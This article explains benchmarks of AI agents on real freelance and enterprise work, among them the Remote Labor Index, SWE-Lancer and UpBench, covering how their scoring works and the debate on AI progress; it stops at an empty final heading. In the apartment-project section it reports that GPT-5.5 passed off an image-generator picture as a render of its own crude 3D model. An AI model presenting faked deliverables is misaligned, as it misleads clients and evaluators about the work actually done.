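# AI agents on realistic remote-work and enterprise tasks: low success rates, 2024–2026

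## What these tests measure and why low scores entered the debate on AI progress

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to act on files, programs and websites. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested agents on the kinds of computer work that people are paid to do: freelance commissions, office tasks in simulated companies, assignments written by bankers and lawyers, and in a few cases running a small business. The agents completed far fewer of these jobs than their results on other benchmarks had suggested. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems marked by a common method, and most of the well-known ones cover coding, mathematics or academic knowledge. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues reported that the best agent they tested matched the professional's work on 2.5% of real freelance projects.

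Scores on these tests have risen but are still low compared with the same models' results on other tests. People who disagree about how fast AI will develop cite these scores to support opposite conclusions, so it matters what a score of 2.5%, 20% or 65% measures.

### What happens in a test run

A language model on its own takes in text and images and returns text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and limits. The model requests an action in writing, such as running a command or clicking at a point on the screen. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, often as a screenshot. The model then requests the next action, and this can go on for hours. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who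 evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

In one Remote Labor Index commission, included in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut centre stone instead of its emerald-cut one. The client asks for a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The agent receives this brief, an image file containing a photograph and a table of specifications, and a note on which file formats the judges can open. It may write a script for a 3D program, render the ring, look at the picture and correct the script, but nobody answers its questions or comments on a draft. When it stops, human evaluators take the files it has produced as the deliverable and compare them with the ring that a freelancer made.

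Graders generally check the final state of the files or software rather than relying on the agent's own report. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but it passes only if the reservation exists in the database. The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful testers repeat runs when they have the resources.

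### Full completion, partial credit and comparison with a person

The strictest measure is the full completion rate, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every requirement. Partial credit gives the agent a score for the share of steps or requirements it met, even when the task as a whole fails. Testers usually calculate partial credit with a rubric, a list of separate requirements that a person or another AI model uses to mark the deliverable.

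These two scores can lie very far apart for the same agent on the same work. Take a task of ten steps, and an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On average it completes nine steps in ten, so its partial credit averages 90%. To finish the whole task it must get all ten right in a row, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The same sum for other levels of reliability:

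| Chance of getting each step right (also the average partial credit) | Chance of finishing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Once an agent is fairly reliable, a small improvement in its success rate per step lets it finish many more tasks. On ten-step tasks, raising that rate from 90% to 99% adds nine points of partial credit, but it raises the share of tasks finished from about a third to nine in ten.

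But this depends on the failures being spread evenly. Suppose instead that the agent gets nine of the steps right 99% of the time and the remaining one only 5% of the time. Its partial credit still averages about 90%, yet it finishes the task less than 5% of the time, and no amount of polish on the nine good steps will help. A partial score by itself does not distinguish these two agents. (Real steps are not independent either. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, and an agent sometimes catches a mistake and repairs it.)

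Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best agent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks in ordinary computer programs, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. If every task had consisted of ten equal and independent checks, 54.8% partial credit would imply a full completion rate of roughly 0.2%. The actual rate is about a hundred times higher, presumably because the agent passes every check on some tasks and very few on others. This calculation shows why the two scores differ, but it is a poor way to convert one into the other.

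Whether strict completion or rubric scores deserve more weight depends on how serious a failure would be. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix, so the run failed a strict standard of completion without help. Most rubrics would presumably have given it high marks, and a developer might well have been delighted with the result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65% of the rubric items on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, but that the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a colleague had submitted it. They also caution against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may be meeting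 the easier items.

The remaining method is to have evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues turned to it after trying rubrics, because a design could satisfy each listed element and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators ask instead whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The ring shows why a checklist can mislead, since one written in advance would probably not mention the prongs. The version by Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the July 2026 results, looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the Center for AI Safety judged its rounded prongs low-effort and unprofessional.

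A drawback is that the result depends on the judges' point of view. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of three such tests for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that outsiders know little about how the evaluators come to judge work as a paying customer would, rather than by its surface polish.

### When a low score is the test's fault

A model can score low because it lacks the ability or because the test setup kept it from using the ability it has. Elicitation is how fully a setup draws out what a model can do. A poor setup under-elicits, so the score understates the model's ability.

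The first runs of the Remote Labor Index probably understated what the agents could do. According to Brand and Burnham, the agents had one hour in total for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average, on machines with little of the relevant software. Photoshop does not run on the Linux desktop they worked on, so they had to use a weaker free program. In another scaffold, a separate model, Google's Veo 3, produced the videos, and its trouble with rendering text lowered the agent's score.

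By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents worked on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when the task needed one. The Center had also added a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own output.

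The setup probably does not account for most of the original low score. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4% even though the test already had a much longer time limit and more software. But these changes make scores harder to compare over time, because the published rates do not separate the effect of a newer model from that of a better scaffold.

### Self-contained tasks and ordinary work

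A self-contained task includes all the instructions and files needed to do it. Good test design favors such tasks. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. Otherwise a failure can be uninformative, as when an agent saves a script in one folder and the grader looks in another.

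These tests are simpler than ordinary work, in which there may be three versions of a spreadsheet, the colleague who knows which one is right may be away, and the manager may change the request partway through. In all three of the tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the agent gets a single fixed prompt and returns a single set of files. It does not discuss what the client wants or have to consider company policy or strategy. One of the three, APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, adds some disorder by filling the file system with duplicates and half-finished projects that have nothing to do with the task, but Brand and Burnham cannot say how realistic this is. The simplification matters less for freelance projects, because a freelancer starts with little context anyway, but Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with other people.

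A high score on self-contained tasks is weaker evidence than a low one, because it does not show that an agent can hold down the job the tasks came from. Brand and Burnham expect that even if agents scored near-perfectly, people would still be needed and would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. The gap between tasks and jobs also appears in how people use AI at work. They mostly use it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's own polling, cited in its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). A low score is harder to explain away, since the test has already removed many of the difficulties of a real workplace.

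### The dispute

Failures such as a badly modelled ring matter to forecasts about AI because of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term for a period of very rapid and accelerating progress, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do better research, and so on. Research is also long, open-ended work at a computer, so if agents cannot take a freelance project from brief to finished product, one might doubt that they can take over a research programme.

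Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented a strong version of the sceptical case in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a broadcast recorded on 3 July 2026. The argument is that models are excellent at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, so developers can let a model make many attempts and reinforce whatever works. Most jobs lack such checks. The consequences of a manager's decision appear over months, and even then it may be unclear whether the decision was right. On this view, training raises scores where feedback is plentiful, but the gains carry over only weakly to messy work, so low scores on realistic projects are to be expected. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* adds that AI companies pay for new training data that looks practically identical to benchmark questions, which is a reason to discount high scores on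 other tests.

Wiblin presents this as the best argument for the other side but does not fully accept it. On balance, the events of 2026 moved his expected date for human-level AI about a year earlier. The technology writer Ramez Naam does hold the sceptical conclusion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published on 27 September 2026, he estimated that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His first argument, as Noah Smith summarises it in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, is that AI can so far automate only short chunks of the research process, which is much the same as the complaint about freelance work.

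The opposing view, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put forward in his newsletter on 6 July 2026, is that the scores are low but rising fast. The best result on the Remote Labor Index had gone from 2.5% to 16.1% in under a year (the Center for AI Safety's page gives 15.8%), and Clark asked: "What happens to online employment when this reaches 80%?" He is betting that AI systems gain economically useful abilities faster than people can find new things to be better at. He expects scores on the second version of OSWorld to rise as they did on the first, where the top models scored around 30% in July 2025 and recent ones around 75% by June 2026. In *Import AI 455* (2026), two months before the July newsletter, Clark had argued that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours. If so, agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they never finish a thirty-hour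 commission unaided.

The freelance scores give only limited support to either side. The projects are long and fiddly but self-contained, so failure on them is not direct evidence that agents struggle with scattered files and changing requirements. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores to the length of the projects and to a general weakness with images, sound and video, which may matter little in AI research. Scores rose quickly on the first OSWorld, which Clark cites as a precedent, but that does not guarantee a similar rise on the second, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours rather than two minutes.

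How quickly completion rates rise depends partly on which of the two imaginary agents above real agents resemble. If real agents fail because every step is slightly unreliable, modest further gains will let them complete many more projects all at once. Wiblin thinks something like this made coding agents suddenly useful in late 2025, when the chance of a blunder at any one step fell far enough that delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it. If real agents fail because current training hardly improves a few kinds of step, such as judging whether a design looks right or deciding what to work on at all, full completion could stay low while partial credit keeps rising. Wiblin sees agents getting better at messy work, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", but he knows of no evaluation that can establish whether they are improving at it faster or slower than at clean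 work.

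## Real freelance projects judged against the freelancer's own work

The 2.5% score in this dispute comes from the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 finished freelance projects, most of which clients had paid for, gave the briefs to AI agents, and had people compare the results with the freelancers' work.

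### Where the projects came from

Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork, an online freelance marketplace that sorts work into 64 categories. They excluded the categories unsuited to a standardised test, advertised a job in each of the others, and bought samples of past work from freelancers who answered. The 358 freelancers they hired had an average of 89 earlier jobs and 2,341 hours on the platform, and sold them 550 projects at an average price of $41 each. After several rounds of review and the addition of a few dozen projects from other sources, the final set contained 240 projects in 23 categories.

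Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the freelancer's deliverable. Reviewers checked that the brief and files were enough to do the work. They also blurred clients' faces and replaced company names with invented ones. The team has published ten projects and keeps the other 230 private so that developers cannot train models on them.

The index excludes some kinds of work because an agent at a computer cannot do them alone. Local photography requires someone on site, tutoring requires talking to a client, and project management requires a team. The index excludes other kinds because judges could not assess them on the spot. Search engine optimisation takes time to have an effect, and back-end development (writing the code that runs on a website's server) produces little that judges can see in their web-based viewer. Brand and Burnham point out that requiring work to be viewable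 this way tilts the index towards multimedia. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the largest categories.

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress over years, but it lowers the scores, so 2.5% on the index is not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI could do. Excluding work with clients and teams probably raises the scores, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

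The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours and charging an average of $633 per project. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large commissions (up to 450 hours and $22,500) raise the averages. A typical project in the index therefore takes a day or two of work. The freelancers supplied these figures from memory or their own records, and the hours are missing for 16% of projects. But time and price are strongly correlated (0.785), and the average time matches that of 275 completed Upwork jobs that the team sampled as a check.

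### How the judges decide

A judge opens the brief, the input files and both deliverables in the viewer, then gives the agent's work one of three ratings:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's work, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's work.

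The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Three judges rate each project independently, and the majority decides. They have up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average, partly because they are instructed to stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the deliverable unusable. They are also trained to be fair to the agent, which may leave out something minor if the freelancer left out something similar.

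Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judging was reliable, because almost every deliverable failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time.

The team's own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every AI deliverable that the judges had accepted, to catch undeserved passes. Two of the authors also judged one random deliverable from each of 50 projects to catch undeserved failures, and found no case where the judges had been too harsh. But finding no errors in 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8% (at 95% confidence), more than twice the best score at launch. Statistically, the judges could have overlooked as many good deliverables as they found, though this seems unlikely given how bad most of the failures were.

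Another problem is that the freelancer's work automatically counts as a success. The team kept only projects whose deliverable fulfilled the brief, and freelancers choosing a sample to sell presumably did not pick their worst. A second freelancer, working from the same brief and not allowed to ask questions, would surely sometimes fall short of the first. Mazeika and colleagues report no such trial, so nobody knows whether a competent person would score 95% on the index or 70%.

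### Elo and autoflation

At launch every agent scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, too narrow a range to rank them by, so the team also had judges compare agents with each other. A judge sees two AI deliverables for the same project and decides which is closer to completing the project and which has higher overall quality. The quality judgment counts only when both deliverables have completed the project.

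From these votes the team calculates Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two agents have ratings A and B, the chance that judges prefer the first agent's work is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The freelancers' rating is fixed at 1,000. Manus, a commercial agent that had the top score at launch, reached 509, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 411. With that gap, judges would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. Against the freelancer, Manus would lose at odds of about 17 to 1. (That is a somewhat better chance than its measured 2.5%, since a single set of ratings has to fit all the comparisons at once.) Newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, so the agents were improving even while almost none of their work was acceptable.

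The last measure, which the team calls "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole bundle of projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the freelancer's price for a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest AI deliverable that judges accepted. If every agent failed, A is infinite and the project is counted at the freelancer's price. Suppose the bundle held three projects, priced at $200, $600 and $1,200, and an agent completed only the first, for $3. The bundle would then cost $1,803 instead of $2,000, and autoflation would be just under 10%.

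The autoflation formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. An AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average at launch, but at a success rate of 2.5% a client would pay for about 40 attempts, or roughly $94, to get one success. Someone would also have to review the other 39. Even without that cost, autoflation was close to zero at launch, as was the share of the projects' total price that the agents earned.

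### The scores so far

The scores below up to Claude Fable 5 come from Scale AI's public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last five come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen about the leaderboard of 10 November 2026. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals, so the last column adds rough 95% ranges, which treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar projects.

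| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | 2–7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | 4–10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | 5–13% |
| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini Argon 4" in the article) | 17.1% | 41 | 13–22% |
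| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 14–23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best in November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

At launch, Manus completed six projects, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five each, and GPT-5 four. These differences are too small for the ranking to mean much, but the later rise from six projects to 38 is far too large to be luck.

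The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* gave an earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the team could evaluate the other 22. A score of 16.1% is 35 out of 218 projects, so the later score of 38 out of 240 implies that Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22.

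The November scores deserve more caution than the rest because they come from one news article. The article, in Welingelichte Kringen, does attribute the news to a post by the Center for AI Safety itself, and each of the five percentages corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, as real scores would. The jump between two versions of one model is striking, from 43 projects for Fable 5.1 to 99 for Fable 5.2. The article mentions a 24-hour limit and a budget for each project, but not the size of the budget or whether anything else in the setup had changed. If the 41.3% is right, the best agent still fails 141 of the 240 projects, but the top score on the index is now well above the floor.

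### How much of the rise is due to the setup

The agents of 2026 worked under much better conditions than those of 2025. At launch the team used three kinds of scaffold. Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent are finished products and ran more or less as sold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in a Scale AI scaffold that let it use a mouse and keyboard on a remote Linux machine. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in OpenHands, where an agent types commands and calls other models to generate images, speech and video. GPT-5 ran in both the Scale AI scaffold and OpenHands, and completed two projects with the mouse and keyboard and four with typed commands.

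The one-hour limit that Brand and Burnham criticised was the default for the mouse-and-keyboard scaffold, so their criticism applies most clearly there and less clearly to Manus, which had the best score and ran in its own environment. They also object that OpenHands steered agents towards the generation tools. The prompt told agents to "absolutely use these tools" whenever a task called for one, which may have discouraged them from alternatives such as animating a video in code.

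The $30 cap on spending per project did not limit the agents, because none of them reached it. The average cost was $2.34, and most agents submitted their work after spending less than a tenth of the cap.

In reply to Brand and Burnham, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI said they had since upgraded the setup. Claude Opus 4.5, tested after the upgrade, completed nine projects, compared with five for Sonnet 4.5 under the old conditions. The newer model and better setup together added four projects, which is decent evidence that the old setup did not cause the low launch scores. It is weaker evidence about later models, because a long time limit helps only an agent that can use the extra hours productively.

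By July 2026, agents had 24 hours and $50 or $150 per project, and the Center for AI Safety had stopped building its own scaffolds for these runs. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. It also paired the working agent with a second agent that critiques its work, a setup it calls a worker-critic loop. The first agent revises until the critic finds no more problems or the budget runs out. The Center says this improves results but doesn't say by how much.

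The team has not published a run of an old model in the new setup, or of a new model without the critic, so the effect of the setup can't be separated from that of the models. The closest to a fair comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models that the Center tested at the same time in the same kind of scaffold. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but because of its higher price, it needed that money to finish most projects. Most of the difference is probably due to the model. No such comparison exists for the earlier rise from 2.5% to 8.3%.

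### What went wrong and what went right

Judges had to justify each rating in writing. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the justifications from roughly 400 evaluations of the launch agents and sorted the problems into four groups. The shares add up to more than 100% because a deliverable can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
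| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, or the wrong format |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Anyone who opened the folder before sending it would notice many of these mistakes, such as a video that lasts only eight seconds. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant moving through a building in a 3D program or playing a game they had just built.

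A critic agent that opens every file should catch empty files and missing parts. It should help less with poor quality, because fixing that requires both recognizing the problem and having the skill to correct it. Poor quality therefore probably accounts for a larger share of failures in 2026 than it did at launch. This is hard to confirm because Scale AI still shows the launch agents' failure breakdown beside the 2026 scores. But the three Fable 5 deliverables that the Center for AI Safety displayed fit the pattern. All three look like serious attempts, but the Center says a client would not accept any of them.

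The successes at launch were mostly in audio and images, with some report writing and data collection. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe photographs. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with an interactive data visualisation for the web, which requires only code. Several of these jobs can be done almost entirely with one specialised tool or one kind of skill. The length of a project in human hours did not predict failure.

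### An apartment on paper

One of the ten public projects is to redesign an apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The client wants three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts, one of which the designer should develop in detail.

Each bathroom design needs at least three realistic pictures (renders), a materials sheet, and the 3D model used to make the pictures. Each furniture layout needs a plan with dimensions in feet and inches, although the scanned plan is metric. The chosen layout also needs drawings for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The client also wants the scanned plan redrawn to scale as a technical drawing. Brand and Burnham report a human time of 22 hours for this project.

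The renders have to match the 3D model, the model has to match the floor plan, and the floor plan has to match the measurements. An agent can produce each file separately without much trouble and still end up with files that are inconsistent with each other.

GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but the Center for AI Safety found that it came from an image generator and was not a render of GPT-5.5's 3D model. The 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures, which a client who looked only at the picture might have missed. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models. Fable 5's were the best of the three, but still not good enough to accept.

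The fake also raises a doubt about human judging. At launch, 20 minutes per project was enough because most deliverables had glaring errors. Judges need more time and skill to find errors inside a 3D file when the picture made from it looks good. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less as deliverables became more complex, and suggested longer evaluations and more experienced evaluators. If the evaluations haven't been lengthened since, the 2026 scores may be too high, because hurried judges would tend to accept polished but faulty work.

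### Why an automated judge failed

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace it. The judge, an agent based on a leading model, opens the AI's and the freelancer's deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's strictness using four models that people had already rated (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max), choosing a single threshold at which the judge accepted about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted.

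It then ran the judge, with the same threshold, on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| The four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did, and more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's. But it ranked the models in almost the same order as the human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

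The Center's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, rotate the model and compare it with the picture. Agents are still bad at operating such programs, so an AI judge tends to miss the kinds of flaws that are common in AI work.

This also explains why the judge ranked the models well but got the numbers wrong. A stronger model's work is usually better in both appearance and substance, so a judge that sees mainly appearance will still rank the models in roughly the right order. But the Center had set the passing threshold using older deliverables, most of which were visibly bad, and among those a decent appearance was a fair sign of decent work. The newer models improved appearance faster than substance, so many of their deliverables passed when they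 should have failed.

The worker-critic loop may have made things worse, although the Center does not raise this possibility. The new models kept revising their deliverables until another AI agent stopped objecting, which selects for work in which an AI finds no fault. The four earlier models probably ran without a critic. If so, the threshold came from work that had not gone through this selection.

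The Center concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring how much work an agent can do. OpenAI came to a similar view with GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, where the automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Automated judging is less difficult when the judge only has to check specific facts in a text. In APEX-Agents, an AI model grades answers, which are mostly text, against a rubric of such facts, an approach Brand and Burnham consider reasonable.

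## Freelance work counted in dollars and in parts of jobs

In February 2025, eight months before the Remote Labor Index came out, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a test made of freelance programming jobs with a combined price of $1 million. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $403,000. Manus, the best agent at the launch of the Remote Labor Index, earned $1,720 out of $143,991. Most of the jobs in both tests came from Upwork, and better models do not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model from the same company, earned only $1,280 on the index. (Nobody paid any of these models. "Earned" means the combined price of the jobs they completed.)

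### A million dollars of programming jobs

*SWE-Lancer*, a Ben's Bites newsletter article on the test, describes 1,488 software jobs that ranged from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. Some are coding tasks, in which the model has to fix a bug in an existing program or add a feature to it. The others are managerial tasks, in which the model has to pick the best of several freelancers' proposals for doing a job.

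OpenAI grades the coding tasks with end-to-end tests, which are scripts that operate the finished program as a user would. If a bug stops people from uploading receipts, the script might log in, upload a receipt and check that it appears. According to DX's *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, the researchers had each test verified three times. For the managerial tasks, the correct answer is the proposal that the real engineering manager chose.

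Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s SWE-Lancer Benchmark* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones on the public half of the test. It earned $208,050 of the $500,800 available, or 41.5%.

Luck can inflate the managerial score. If there were four proposals to choose from, guessing would score 25%, whereas random changes to a program would fix almost nothing. The dollar values also overstate the model's work, because they are the prices of programming jobs. A model that picks the right proposal for a $1,000 feature is credited with $1,000 even though it hasn't written the feature.

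Later models scored higher. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer*, a page that collects scores from other sources, lists GPT-4o at 32.6%, GPT-4.5 at 37.3% and GPT-5.1 Codex, OpenAI's coding model of late 2025, at 66.3%. The size of the rise is uncertain because these scores may cover different subsets of the tasks. Later models may also have seen some of the answers during training. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a version of the test in a public library of AI tests, takes all its tasks from the open-source code of Expensify, which makes expense-tracking software. Anyone can read the accepted fixes there, including companies that gather training data.

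SWE-Lancer seems to have dropped out of regular use. LLM Stats lists scores for only four models, and the top one is from 2025. Anyone can still run the Inspect Evals version.

### Dollars earned on the Remote Labor Index

At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues added up the freelancers' prices for the projects that each agent completed:

| Agent | Projects completed (of 240) | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 | Average price of a completed project |
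|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5 (typed commands) | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 (mouse and keyboard) | 2 | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Every agent earned a smaller share of the money than its share of completed projects. To see how this happens, take ten jobs, nine priced at $100 and one at $4,100, for a total of $5,000. An agent that finishes three of the cheap jobs has completed 30% of the jobs and earned 6% of the money. An agent that finishes only the expensive job has completed 10% of the jobs and earned 82% of the money. In general,

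dollar share = completion share × (average price of completed jobs ÷ average price of all jobs)

For Manus this is 2.5% × ($287 ÷ $600), or 1.2%.

The table is weak evidence that agents can do only the cheap projects. The median price in the index is only $200, so six projects drawn at random would probably average well below $600, and Manus's six averaged more than the median.

Because agents completed so few projects, the dollar figures also depend heavily on chance. The most expensive project in the index cost $22,500, about 16% of the total. If Manus had completed it too, its dollar share would have risen from 1.2% to 16.8%, but its automation rate only from 2.5% to 2.9%. The automation rate is therefore the steadier measure of what an agent can do. The dollar share is mainly useful for estimating how much of a client's spending AI could replace.

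### Why the results are so far apart

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a share of the money on the public half of SWE-Lancer about 35 times as large as Manus's share on the index. By a rough calculation, Sonnet passed 37% of all tasks, coding and managerial together, which is 15 times Manus's 2.5%. This assumes that the original public half had about the same mix of tasks as the Inspect Evals version, which contains 198 coding tasks and 265 managerial ones. The remaining factor of a little over two comes from prices, because the projects Manus completed were cheaper than average for the index, while the tasks Sonnet passed were, if anything, slightly more expensive than average for SWE-Lancer.

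Without the managerial tasks, Sonnet's pass rate falls from 37% to 26.2%. Sonnet, an older model writing code, still succeeded about ten times as often as a newer agent doing freelance projects of all kinds. Differences in the type of work, the grading and the size of the jobs probably explain the gap.

A third test, *UpBench*, included two of the same models. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who all work at Upwork, ran agents on 322 Upwork jobs that they describe as simple and well defined. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of these jobs, compared with 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9%, compared with 0.8%. The agents in UpBench had far poorer tools, with no web access and little more than a way to read text attachments and save files. The higher completion rates must therefore come from easier jobs or more lenient marking.

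UpBench gives some support to the idea that software work is easier for agents. The three agents that Yi and colleagues tested completed 53% to 68% of the jobs in web, mobile and software development, and 6% to 21% of those in administrative support. The graders used the same method throughout, so a difference in marking does not explain the gap. But there were only about 20 software jobs, and the missing tools may have hurt the administrative work more, since much of it was data entry and transcription. UpBench also has no design or video category, so it can't show how much harder multimedia work would have been.

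UpBench was marked very differently from the Remote Labor Index. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled them critical, important, optional or "pitfall" (something to avoid). An agent had to meet every critical and important criterion to complete a job, but each criterion had to be something a grader could check in a minute or two, such as a length of 90 to 120 words. The freelancers were told to avoid subjective terms such as "professional" and "high-quality". Judges for the Remote Labor Index have to assess those qualities, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that UpBench's criteria miss much of what makes a real client accept work. The agents may also have seen the criteria, because the published procedure lists the rubric among their inputs from the first attempt.

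SWE-Lancer's tests have a similar limitation. They show that a program works, but a reviewer may reject working code for other reasons. The tests also make the job easier. In the Inspect Evals version, an agent can use a tool that runs the program through the same operations the grader uses. If the bug is still there, the agent can try again before it submits. An agent that has modelled a ring or an apartment has no such tool to check whether a client would like it.

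Job size is the hardest of these explanations to assess. Mazeika and colleagues report that projects in the index take people more than twice as long, on average, as tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks. But a SWE-Lancer job cost $672 on average, slightly more than a project in the index, although programmers may charge more per hour. Within the index, project length did not predict whether agents failed, so it is doubtful that length alone explains much of the gap.

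Nobody has graded the same jobs by both methods, so it is impossible to say how much each of these causes contributes to the remaining tenfold gap. The kind of work and the grading method are also hard to separate in principle, because a programmer can write a test for whether a receipt uploads, but nobody knows how to write one for whether an animation looks good. A benchmark made of testable jobs will therefore tend to contain the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

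### One round of expert feedback

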